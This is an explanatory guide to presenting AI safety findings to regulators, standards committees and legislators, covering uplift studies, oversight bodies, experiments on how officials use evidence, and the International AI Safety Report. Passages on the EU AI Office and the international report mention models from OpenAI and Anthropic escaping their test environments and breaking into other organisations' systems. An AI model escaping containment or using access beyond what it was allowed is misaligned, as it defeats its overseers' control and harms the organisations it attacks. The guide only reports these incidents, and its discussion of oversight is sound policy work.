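# How to write AI safety findings so that regulators and standards bodies can use them

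## Who uses AI safety findings, and for which decisions

AI safety findings cover what AI systems can do, how they tend to behave, and how well their safeguards work. AI developers, universities, independent testing firms and government laboratories each produce many of these findings. Most first appear in research papers or in system cards, which are public documents where developers describe a model and its safety tests. People who make or apply rules about AI need the same findings for other purposes and usually read about them in other documents.

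AI safety findings are used officially mostly by four groups. Case officers at regulators decide whether a developer's filing shows compliance with the law and whether to ask for more. Standards committees decide which sentences go into a technical standard and whether anyone can check them. Legislators and their staff want to know whether there is a problem and what a law would do about it. Government technical institutes test models themselves and advise the other three groups.

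### What a test result consists of

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model could help an untrained person plan a biology experiment. It gives the model 100 written accounts of failed experiments and counts how often the model finds the fault. This is a model evaluation, a planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. If the laboratory then uses the same 100 accounts and scoring rule for every new model so that it can compare their scores, it has a benchmark.

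The score depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability. With a plain question, the model solves 45 of the problems. When the testers add a search tool, rewrite the prompt and allow several attempts, it solves 62. A regulator who sees only the 45, without learning how the testers got it, may think the model weaker than it is. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that government testing bodies developed for independent evaluators, also warns that testers can fit their methods so closely to one test that the score makes the model look stronger than it is.

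A benchmark score doesn't measure whether people do a task better with the model's help. To test this, the laboratory gives 80 people without biology training the same planning task, 40 using the model and 40 using an ordinary internet search. If 24 succeed with the model (60%) and 16 with the search (40%), the model's uplift over internet search is 20 percentage points. The uplift depends heavily on the comparison group, and would probably be larger if that group had no help at all.

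Those 20 points are also the effect size, which is how large the measured difference is. How certain it is depends mostly on the number of people. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. With 40 people in each group, the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 41 points, so the laboratory cannot rule out that the model made no difference. With 400 in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 13 to 27 points.

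Two further questions concern the study's design. Internal validity is whether the study supports its conclusion about what it tested. If participants chose their own group and the more confident ones chose the model, the 20 points may be partly due to confidence. Assigning people at random removes that doubt. External validity is whether the result holds outside the conditions of the test, which random assignment does not address. A result based on paper plans finished in an afternoon may not hold for weeks of work at a bench.

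Authors who write for officials easily run together three kinds of statement about such a result. Here is one of each, for the larger version of the invented study:

- Finding: "Of 800 untrained people whom we assigned at random, 60% completed the planning task with the model and 40% with internet search, a difference of 20 points (95% confidence interval 13 to 27)."
- Interpretation: "The model probably makes laboratory planning easier for people without training."
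- Recommendation: "The developer should hold back the release until the model refuses detailed requests of this kind from anonymous users."

Interpreting a finding and making a recommendation from it both rely on premises that the study did not test. A reader might accept the finding but reject the interpretation, for instance because the task was too easy to represent real laboratory work. Even a reader who accepts both could reject the recommendation because the refusals would also affect students and hospital staff. The Network left the interpretation of results out of its guide.

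### The main bodies

Several of these bodies have changed their names or powers recently.

- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many systems. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
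- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes measurement methods and voluntary guidelines. It does not regulate AI developers.
- NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. Its current name, which heads NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, dates from autumn 2026.
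- The UK AI Security Institute, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute, tests models from within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It works by agreement with developers and cannot compel access or block a release.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members agree on methods; it has no power over developers.
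- The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish voluntary worldwide standards for AI.
- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, are writing standards to support the AI Act at the Commission's request.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, writes standards for digital technology, among them standards on the security of AI systems.

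The American name change follows a September 2026 executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). For now, the order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one. Reports from before the change use the name CAISI.

### The technical institute

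A technical institute normally reads a finding in a test report, either its own or one from a developer or a partner institute. Its staff are the most likely readers to want the full method, because they may have to run the test again. But no general rule requires them to read an outsider's report, and in the United States they need developers' consent even to get access to models before release. CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also cover evaluations before release.

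NIST directs CAISI's evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI is therefore much more likely to take up a result on biological uplift than one on, say, emotional dependence on chatbots. It is also tasked with representing US interests abroad against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, so it may be unreceptive to an argument for a European rule.

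An institute can advise the other readers only if its results reach them. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says that the center, CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the agency that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the findings, while others expect the unit to gain prominence and perhaps money. Some CAISSI work is still public, and NIST's news list begins with a CAISSI document on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. But the White House's voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, which was finished in August, was still unreleased when CBS News published *White House framework for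 testing AI models remains hidden* in September. Outside researchers therefore have to guess at much of what the American testers look for.

### The case officer

A case officer receives a finding in a filing, which may be a developer's report on a model, a notice of a serious incident, or a reply to the regulator's questions. Many large developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the EU Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories whose models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report.

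In practice, the officer has to read such a filing, because the office cannot judge compliance without it. Length is therefore tolerable, and a missing fact is worse than an extra page because it leads to another round of questions. Several people may also read the same filing. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff, including lawyers and economists as well as technology specialists, so a filing may have to satisfy both an engineer who checks the test and a lawyer who checks whether the legal duty was met.

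The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

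During the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, said in November that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires. But the office still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, so it wrote to both companies again to ask how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. A cover page with a running total would have answered most of these questions if the companies knew the answers, though Virkkunen doubted that they always did.

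The officer's next step depends on the replies. The Newsit article *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly from December. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

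The officer has no similar duty to read an independent researcher's paper, however good it is, but the paper may still reach the officer by other routes. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk.

### The standards committee

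Standards committees consist largely of experts from companies, with some from public bodies, universities and civil society. A finding normally reaches them as a comment on a numbered clause of their shared draft, with replacement wording. In ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, most comments come through national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain or DIN in Germany, while ETSI's member organisations take part directly.

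A standards committee has to address a comment that arrives on time and in the proper form, but it doesn't have to read the study behind it. Members want to know what the clause would say after the change and how an assessor could tell whether a company had met it. "Untrained people plan experiments better with some models" gives them no wording to insert. They could consider "The developer shall compare the performance of people using the model with that of people using internet search, and shall record the difference," although they would still want to know how many people, which tasks, and who pays.

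Standards are voluntary, but in the EU they can acquire legal weight. If the Commission requests a standard for the AI Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A vague clause makes it unclear which companies qualify for this presumption, and companies may rely on the clause for years before the standards committee revises it.

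### The legislator

Legislators and their staff usually learn of a finding from testimony at a hearing or from a briefing of a few pages, written by a parliamentary research service, a committee's own staff or an outside organisation. They may ignore it, and they seldom need to know whether a particular model passed a particular test. The uplift study would interest them if it suggested a danger that existing law does not cover. They would then want to know which companies a new duty would bind, what it would cost, and what it would leave out.

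Legislators sometimes look for evidence themselves. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press. More often, a brief competes with everything else legislators have to read that day, and they can stop after the first paragraph without breaking a rule or missing a deadline. An author probably has one page to state the problem, how certain the evidence is, and what a given law would change. The method can go in an annex for any staff member who wants to check it.

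## Experiments on what officials read and act on

Over the past fifteen years, researchers have run experiments on how public officials respond to research. They give officials study summaries or policy briefs (short, plain-language summaries of evidence on a policy question), vary the contents, and record what the officials then believe, recommend or do. None of the experiments described here involved AI regulators or standards committees. Most participants worked in local government or international development and read about evictions, tax letters, child nutrition and obesity. Still, many officials who receive an AI safety finding will know as little about machine learning as these participants knew about the studies they read.

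### What changes a recommendation

The most detailed experiment comes from Harvard's People Lab. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 US local officials in November 2025. Participants imagined working for a fictional city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Each saw four tables, and each table compared two invented programmes on 15 attributes, such as effect size, evaluation method, cost and the city council's attitude. For each pair, participants said which programme, if either, they would recommend.

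In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers drew the value of every attribute at random, so a programme with a large effect was no more likely than any other to have a large sample or a friendly council. They measured the influence of each attribute by comparing how often participants recommended programmes with different values of it, averaged over everything else in the table.

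| Change in the summary | Change in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Programme can use existing processes | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |

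The last two rows should worry anyone who writes up careful studies. Participants gave a larger study hardly any extra credit, although size mattered a lot in the housing scenario, where 6% of the city's low-income families faced eviction. Among 20 renters that is about one eviction, so chance could easily make a useless programme look like a complete success. Among 5,000 renters it is about 300, and chance matters far less. Participants also gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or from a guided discussion with people who had taken part in the programme.

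The setting may explain some of this, since participants' answers had no consequences and they may have assumed that somebody had already vetted the studies. Officials with more research experience or more trust in scientists seemed to pay more attention to the evaluation method, but almost none of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Spohn and colleagues found no meaningful difference between supervisors and frontline staff.

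The sample also has limits. The researchers guessed the email addresses of 227,721 local government employees from public information, and 0.7% of them answered. Over 70% of respondents were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Only 2.5% held elected office and more than three-quarters were lower-level managers or frontline staff, so in rank they are closer to a regulator's case officers than to legislators.

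### The halo effect

Spohn and colleagues also asked participants to rate the evidence for each programme. Participants rated a study's internal validity a third of a standard deviation higher when the programme had a large effect than when it had no effect, although the study was otherwise the same. Their ratings of its external validity rose by about half as much. This is a halo effect, in which one impressive feature improves readers' opinion of unrelated features.

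This inference is only partly reasonable. In a sample of a given size, chance is a less likely explanation for a large difference than for a small one. But a large difference does not show that the groups were comparable at the start, and a design flaw may be why it is large. In the previous section's invented uplift study, letting participants choose their own group could have inflated the uplift and, if these officials are typical, also made the study more believable.

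Naming the method is therefore probably not enough to make a reader discount a weak result. An author could also say how the method affects the number: "Participants chose their own group, so some of the 20 points may reflect confidence rather than help from the model." These experiments did not test such a sentence on officials, but it would at least save readers from having to work out what the method means for the result, a step most participants seem to have skipped.

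### What research documents leave out

Spohn and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to code 15,995 documents from 27 online collections of policy research, so that they could compare what officials respond to with what they can find. About 88% of the documents reported the evaluation method and 72% reported the sample size, but neither had much influence in the experiment. Only about 30% gave any information on cost, fewer than 12% mentioned the political context, and fewer than 2% reported whether anyone had replicated the result. The researchers warn that the model's coding may be noisy or biased. Yes-or-no coding also doesn't measure how well a document covers a subject.

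The paper concludes that researchers and officials are mismatched, and it lists replication among the things officials value most. Its results make the claim about replication look too strong. A successful replication did not meaningfully raise recommendations unless it found a larger effect than the original study, so participants were probably responding to effect size again. The mismatch also doesn't justify leaving out the method, because somebody has to check the result before an official relies on it, and a technical institute can't do that from a headline number.

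The figures on cost are more useful to an author. An evaluation report that proposes a test for all developers could state what the test cost, how many staff it took and whether a company could add it to its existing checks. Political support is harder to handle, because a laboratory usually has no special knowledge of it and a test report that discusses which politicians favour a rule will look like advocacy. If political support matters, it belongs in a covering letter.

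### Mayors who changed their policy

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy. The experiments go further than survey answers about invented programmes, which do not show what officials do in office.

In the first experiment, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Each had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could offer to give some up to learn the result of a real study. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and about 9% more for a large study than for a small one. Most received the result whatever they had offered, so the researchers could see how officials in general changed their estimates, not only those keenest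 to learn the result.

The researchers described the new estimate as a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

Here w is the weight the official gives to the study, which averaged about one-third. An official who expected an effect of 0.4 and read about a study that found 0.1 would typically revise that estimate to about 0.3. Individuals varied a lot, and 28% did not change their estimate, though some of them may have made changes too small for the answer scale to record.

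Officials gave more weight to large studies, moving their estimates about 46% of the way towards a large study's result and 33% of the way towards a small one's. But they greatly underestimated the importance of sample size. The large studies had at least ten times as many participants, and by the paper's formula, an official who gives a small study a weight of 33% should give one ten times its size more than 80%. The officials did not distinguish between studies from richer and poorer countries, which Hjort and colleagues had not expected.

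Sample size mattered here but barely at all in the American experiment, perhaps because the Brazilian officials knew only two facts about each study, its location and its sample size, while the American tables had 15 rows. The difference could also arise because one experiment measured a belief and the other a recommendation. Still, it seems likely that officials notice a sample size when it appears beside the result and overlook it when it is one detail among many.

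The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a national convention. Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited attended and took home a printed policy brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, about 32% of municipalities used such reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

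That is a real change in policy from less than an hour's contact, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The researchers also chose a cheap, uncontroversial measure that helps a mayor's budget, and they cannot rule out that a recommendation without any research would have worked as well. They did not test the brief by itself. They later emailed a link to it to the invited mayors who had not attended, and few clicked.

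Even governments that run their own trials often leave the results unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 73 randomised trials by 30 US cities of new wording or designs for their messages to residents. The cities adopted the new version in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence only weakly predicted which ones. The best predictor was whether the city already sent the message before the trial. Cities were much less likely to keep using a message they had created for the trial. This fits the preference in the People Lab experiment for programmes that use existing processes. It also suggests, though nobody has tested this, that an AI safety finding is more likely to be used if it fits a clause already under revision or a form that companies already fill in.

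Disappointing results can also reduce policymakers' demand for experiments. Briscese and List (2024) found this effect among policymakers who had been too optimistic about a programme, even though they did adjust their views to the evidence.

### Experiments with policy briefs

*What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012) tested a brief without any meeting or presentation. The researchers emailed more than 75,000 people on the contact lists of two development research organisations, and 807 completed the first survey. The researchers then divided these respondents at random into four groups. One received a three-page brief on whether farming programmes improve child nutrition. Another received the same brief with an opinion piece by a named expert, and a third received the same opinion piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The control group received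 a brief on a different subject. The same four researchers also published a journal article, *What is the Impact of a Policy Brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013).

The brief reported little evidence that the programmes improved nutrition, perhaps because the underlying studies were too small. Its readers were between 11 and 27 percentage points more likely than the control group to have an opinion on the strength of the evidence, depending on the type of programme. But the average rating of that evidence did not change significantly. Readers who had already thought the evidence very strong tended to praise the brief and keep their opinion.

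Only 412 people answered the first follow-up survey, so the experiment could have missed modest changes of opinion. It still suggests that a brief is better at informing newcomers than at persuading people who have made up their minds. Legislators' staff may include newcomers to AI safety, but there are probably few left on a standards committee that has argued over a clause for a year.

The opinion piece had no detectable effect on what readers believed, but it made them more likely to say they would pass the message on. Readers were much less likely to follow through on actions that took more effort. A week later, 60% of the 141 who intended to tell somebody about the brief had done so, compared with 26% of the 99 who intended to read the full study. Even many interested readers will therefore probably miss a vital qualification that appears only in the full report.

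*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of brief on how planning rules could help reduce obesity. The first was a conventional summary for health experts, shortened and rewritten in plain language. The second told stories about people in two differently planned neighbourhoods, the third presented the risks through comparisons and graphics, and the fourth combined the stories with the risk material. The researchers invited 7,950 elected US local officials, and 331 completed the survey.

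About 87% of readers found their brief easy to understand and 42% said they were likely to use it, and none of the four briefs clearly did better than the others. The conventional version did best on one question, with 58.5% of its readers saying it gave local governments a strong reason to act, compared with 31.7% for the stories. These results give little support to the advice to open with a human story, although readers reported that the stories affected them more emotionally. All four briefs were carefully written, which may have hidden differences that would appear between ordinary ones.

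### How much a larger impact is worth

Officials may prefer a large effect to none and still misjudge how much better one programme is than another. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, a working paper that later appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked US federal employees how much they valued programmes that differed in impact. The registration for this trial, *Understanding and Improving Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Bell and Toma, 2021), lists three features that determined a programme's impact: its scope, the type of outcome, and how long the effect lasted.

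The measure was elasticity, the percentage change in an official's valuation for each 1% change in impact. If officials valued programmes in proportion to what they achieved, it would be 1. Toma and Bell found 0.33, so a programme with 10% more impact was worth only about 3.3% more to them. Experience in evaluation did not predict who did better, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*

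Two simple aids together raised the elasticity by 0.20 on average, to about 0.53. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined the features of the impact into a single figure. The side-by-side display may partly explain the strong response to effect size in the People Lab experiment, where every participant saw programmes that way.

A safety report can easily use the first of these aids by printing a model's result next to that of an earlier model or of people with internet search. The second is riskier because an index that combines, for example, the likelihood and severity of misuse depends on weights that somebody chose, and a reader who sees only the total cannot question those weights.

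### How far the results apply to AI regulators

Most participants in these experiments were local officials or people who had volunteered to read about research. Volunteers probably like research more than their colleagues do. Except for the mayors and the American cities, almost all participants made choices that had no consequences or reported on their own behaviour.

The readers described in the previous section also work under different conditions from the officials in the experiments, who usually read alone and answered within minutes. A case officer can ask an engineer about the method or write back with questions. A standards committee discusses wording for months and needs agreement among people with opposing interests, and none of the experiments reproduced this. Staff at a technical institute are perhaps the least likely to give a focus group and a randomised experiment equal weight.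 The results are most informative about legislators' staff and about senior officials who read a summary between meetings.

Nearly all of these studies asked officials to judge a programme that might do some good. An AI safety finding more often describes a danger, and officials must decide whether to impose a burden on a company. Nobody has tested whether officials respond to the size of a danger as strongly as they do to the size of a benefit, or whether they examine bad news about a powerful industry much more critically.

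### Length

Practitioners often advise authors to write one page for officials. None of the experiments above compared one page with five, or with fifty.

The nearest evidence comes from pilots for the People Lab experiment, in which Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference in participants' choices between tables with fewer than 10 attributes and tables with more than 20. In the nutrition experiment, two of the three briefs were longer because they included the opinion piece, and they were not detectably worse at changing beliefs. Both results count against cutting useful facts just to save space. But neither shows that an official will read a long document, because a table of 20 short rows is still short.

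Other studies count downloads, which show whether people obtain a report but not whether they read it. *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* (Doemeland and Trevino, 2014) found that more than 31% of the bank's policy reports had never been downloaded and only about 13% had been downloaded at least 250 times. More expensive and complex reports tended to be downloaded more. Reuters reported in *UN report finds United Nations reports are not widely read* (2025) that the UN had found that one in five of its own reports had fewer than 1,000 downloads. A lack of downloads can't be blamed on length, since people who never open a report don't reach the pages that might put them off. The title, timing and distribution may matter more.

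A 2002 survey that Dodson and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring what policymakers actually read. Respondents said they read 27% of the material they received in detail, never got to 35%, and presumably skimmed the rest. The figures are old and self-reported, but they are a good reason to put the main result at the top.

Institutions also set their own length limits. The UK Parliament's science office publishes POSTnotes, which summarise research in about four pages. The US Congressional Research Service publishes two-page briefings called In Focus. Select committees of the House of Commons usually ask for written evidence of no more than 3,000 words, with numbered paragraphs and a summary. Authors can use such limits to learn what a particular reader expects, and a submission that ignores them may annoy the staff who process it. The limits are based on editorial experience and the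 need to treat many contributors alike, and they vary between institutions.

A one-page summary is therefore sensible. It suits a legislator who may read no further, and a longer document can start with it, as the International AI Safety Report does with its layers of summaries. No experiment supports limiting the whole document to one page, and that limit would be a mistake in a regulatory filing, which has to be complete. Beynon and colleagues note that published guidance on briefs is often contradictory, for example on whether to include opinions, and that nobody has proved any one format best.

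### Persuasive numbers and misleading ones

The wording of a result can matter more than many of its properties. In the People Lab's housing scenario, a large effect reduced the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%. An author could describe this in at least four ways:

- The eviction rate was 0.5 standard deviations lower.
- The eviction rate was 1.5 percentage points lower.
- The eviction rate was 4.5%, compared with 6% without the programme.
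- The eviction rate was 25% lower.

All four are correct. Yet when Spohn and colleagues presented large effects as percentage changes, participants were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend the programme than when they saw the same effects in standard deviations or percentage points. Raising the sample size from 20 people to 5,000 increased recommendations by about a third as much. How the researchers described costs made little difference.

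An author who wants officials to act will be tempted to report only a relative change, such as "25% lower", but doing so is harmful when the event is rare. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 untrained people complete a dangerous task with internet search and 3 in 1,000 complete it with an AI model. That is a 50% increase, and so is the rise from 40% to 60% in the invented study of the previous section. A reader who sees only the percentage change cannot tell whether the model helped one more person in a thousand or one more in five. The model's developer could mislead in the other direction by reporting an increase of "0.1 percentage points", which sounds negligible even if nobody should be able to complete the task.

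Researchers who study communication with officials make this kind of mistake too. Dodson and colleagues write that officials who considered local data important were over seven times more likely to use the brief. Their figure of 7.39 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the number of people who would use the brief divided by the number who would not, so when a large share say yes, as here, the odds ratio greatly exaggerates the difference in likelihood. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.86 to 52.57. Because the researchers did not vary the amount of local data in the briefs, the result can't show that adding such data makes officials more likely to use one.

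Every way of stating an effect influences the reader somewhat, but some let the reader check more than others. A reader can work out both the 1.5-point difference and the 25% reduction from "4.5%, compared with 6%", but cannot work out either original rate from "25% lower" alone. Authors should therefore give the two rates first when they report a safety finding, with the number of people the rates are based on, and add the percentage change afterwards if it helps. This may lead to fewer recommendations. Regulators can reduce the temptation to give only the percentage change by asking for both rates in every filing.

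## Two reports written for governments

Governments sometimes ask experts to collect the evidence on AI in one document for the people who make rules about it. Two recent reports of this kind use the evidence differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recommends no policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles for new laws, and California passed such a law about three months later.

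### The layers of the International AI Safety Report

The international report originated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. Its three main chapters fill 130 pages. Few officials have time to read that much, so the report opens with several shorter sections.

| Layer | Length | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
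| Key developments | 1 page | Seven changes since January 2025, several with a figure | Fraud, manipulation, jobs and other risks with less news |
| Executive summary | 3 pages | Every type of risk and safeguard, in a few sentences each | References, test methods and most figures |
| Introduction | 2 pages | The purpose, the scope and the quality of the evidence | Most findings on individual risks |
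| One full section, on biological and chemical risks | 7 pages | The evidence with references, the gaps in it and the challenges for policymakers | |

The team also published a separate extended summary for policymakers, which is longer than the executive summary.

The page of key developments lists news and suits readers who know the previous edition. A legislator learns from it that AI agents can reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but learns nothing about fraud or jobs. The executive summary is a much better place to stop because it covers all eight risks in the report.

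The executive summary is less helpful on the strength of the evidence. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues explain that some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, now have robust evidence, while evidence on risks from future capabilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The executive summary includes only a general remark that some risks are already causing harm and others are more uncertain, so readers have to work out which risks belong in each group from the paragraphs on each one.

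Layers can also contradict each other. One page puts the writing team at over 30 members, but the introduction puts it at over 100 because it includes an advisory panel whose members gave only technical feedback. An official who quotes the larger number will overstate how many people wrote the report. Somebody should compare the layers line by line before publication, since most readers will see only one.

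The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so parts of it were already becoming outdated when it appeared in February. The first edition had the same problem, and in October and November 2025 the team published two short Key Updates, one on capabilities and one on safeguards and risk management. The 2026 summary will also need an update. It states that current systems lack the capabilities for "loss of control", which it defines as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An official reading that now would want to know about the summer's escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models, although they do not disprove the statement because the definition is strict.

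### One claim at three lengths

In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help untrained people make weapons. This claim appears in all three opening layers, with different qualifiers in each.

| Layer | What the developers could not rule out | Qualifiers that appear only here |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | That the models could assist novices with weapon development | The developers could not "confidently" rule it out |
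| Executive summary | That the models could assist novices in developing biological or chemical weapons | It is hard to tell how far material barriers still hold people back |
| Key developments | That the models could "meaningfully" help novices develop biological weapons | The doubt remained after tests before release |

The shortest layer has the most exact description of the help, although one would expect qualifiers to disappear gradually as the text gets shorter. The word "meaningfully" matters because nobody could rule out that a model, or an encyclopedia, would assist a novice slightly. But the shortest layer omits the caveat about material barriers, such as getting ingredients and equipment. Without it, a reader may assume that a novice with good instructions is close to having a weapon.

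All three versions are also broader than at least one developer's own statement. Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The word "known" excludes new threats, and none of the three versions has a similar limit.

"Could not rule out" stays in versions of every length, and it is probably the easiest part to misread. It means that a test did not show the model to be safe, not that anyone measured a danger. The smaller version of the invented uplift study, for example, could rule out neither that the model was useless nor that it doubled the success rate. Because a weak test rules out very little, a developer who tests badly can truthfully write the same sentence as one whose model is almost dangerous.

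The phrase can also confuse experts. Bommasani and colleagues write that Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they "were not needed". This reverses the meaning. Anthropic could not rule out that the safeguards were needed. A plainer version would be "Our tests were not good enough to show that the model is safe without these safeguards." The writer could then name the test and say what result would have been reassuring.

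### Words for uncertainty

Climate scientists have worked on how to word uncertainty for much longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors a fixed scale for expressing it.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
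| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also write "extremely likely" for 95–100%, "more likely than not" for anything above 50% and "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%. The ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely. Confidence has a separate scale, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. The panel's guidance reserves the likelihood terms mainly for findings in which the authors have high confidence.

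Defining the words does not ensure that people read them as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and give a number for each probability term. The answers often fell outside the panel's ranges, even when the volunteers could see the official table. They also varied with what the volunteers already believed about climate change.

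Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*. Participants typically placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel meant, reading "very likely" as less likely than intended and "very unlikely" as more likely. In both experiments, answers came closer to the official ranges when the sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The participants were members of the public, and officials who read such reports every week may do better, but printing the number takes so little effort that an author need not wait to find out.

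Bengio and colleagues do not define such a scale in their summary or introduction. They write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". On the climate scale, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%. Here readers have to guess the probability, and those who already worry about jobs may well guess higher than others.

The report describes disagreements, such as the one between economists who expect new jobs to replace lost ones and economists who do not. Each section lists gaps in the evidence. The report also presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute.

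Scenarios show a range of outcomes but not how likely each one is. The executive summary says that progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, which no outcome would contradict. That may be an honest account of what experts know, but it doesn't help a legislator choose which case to prepare for.

A percentage for the weapons claim would be worse than the present wording, because nobody has the data to support one. A confidence term with a reason would fit better, such as "low confidence, because few studies have tested novices in a laboratory." Readers would then know how good the evidence is, and the phrase is short enough for a one-page summary.

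### Why the international report makes no recommendations

Bengio and colleagues say they aim to bring together the scientific evidence to support informed policymaking, and that neither the report nor its advisory panel endorses any regulatory approach. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel. They include China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which regulate AI very differently, but not the United States. The nominees are unlikely to all agree on what governments should do, and a recommendation could have led some contributors to withdraw.

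The writing team also decided what to change in the text, though government nominees could comment on it. At the climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Leaving out recommendations probably made the team's control easier for governments to accept.

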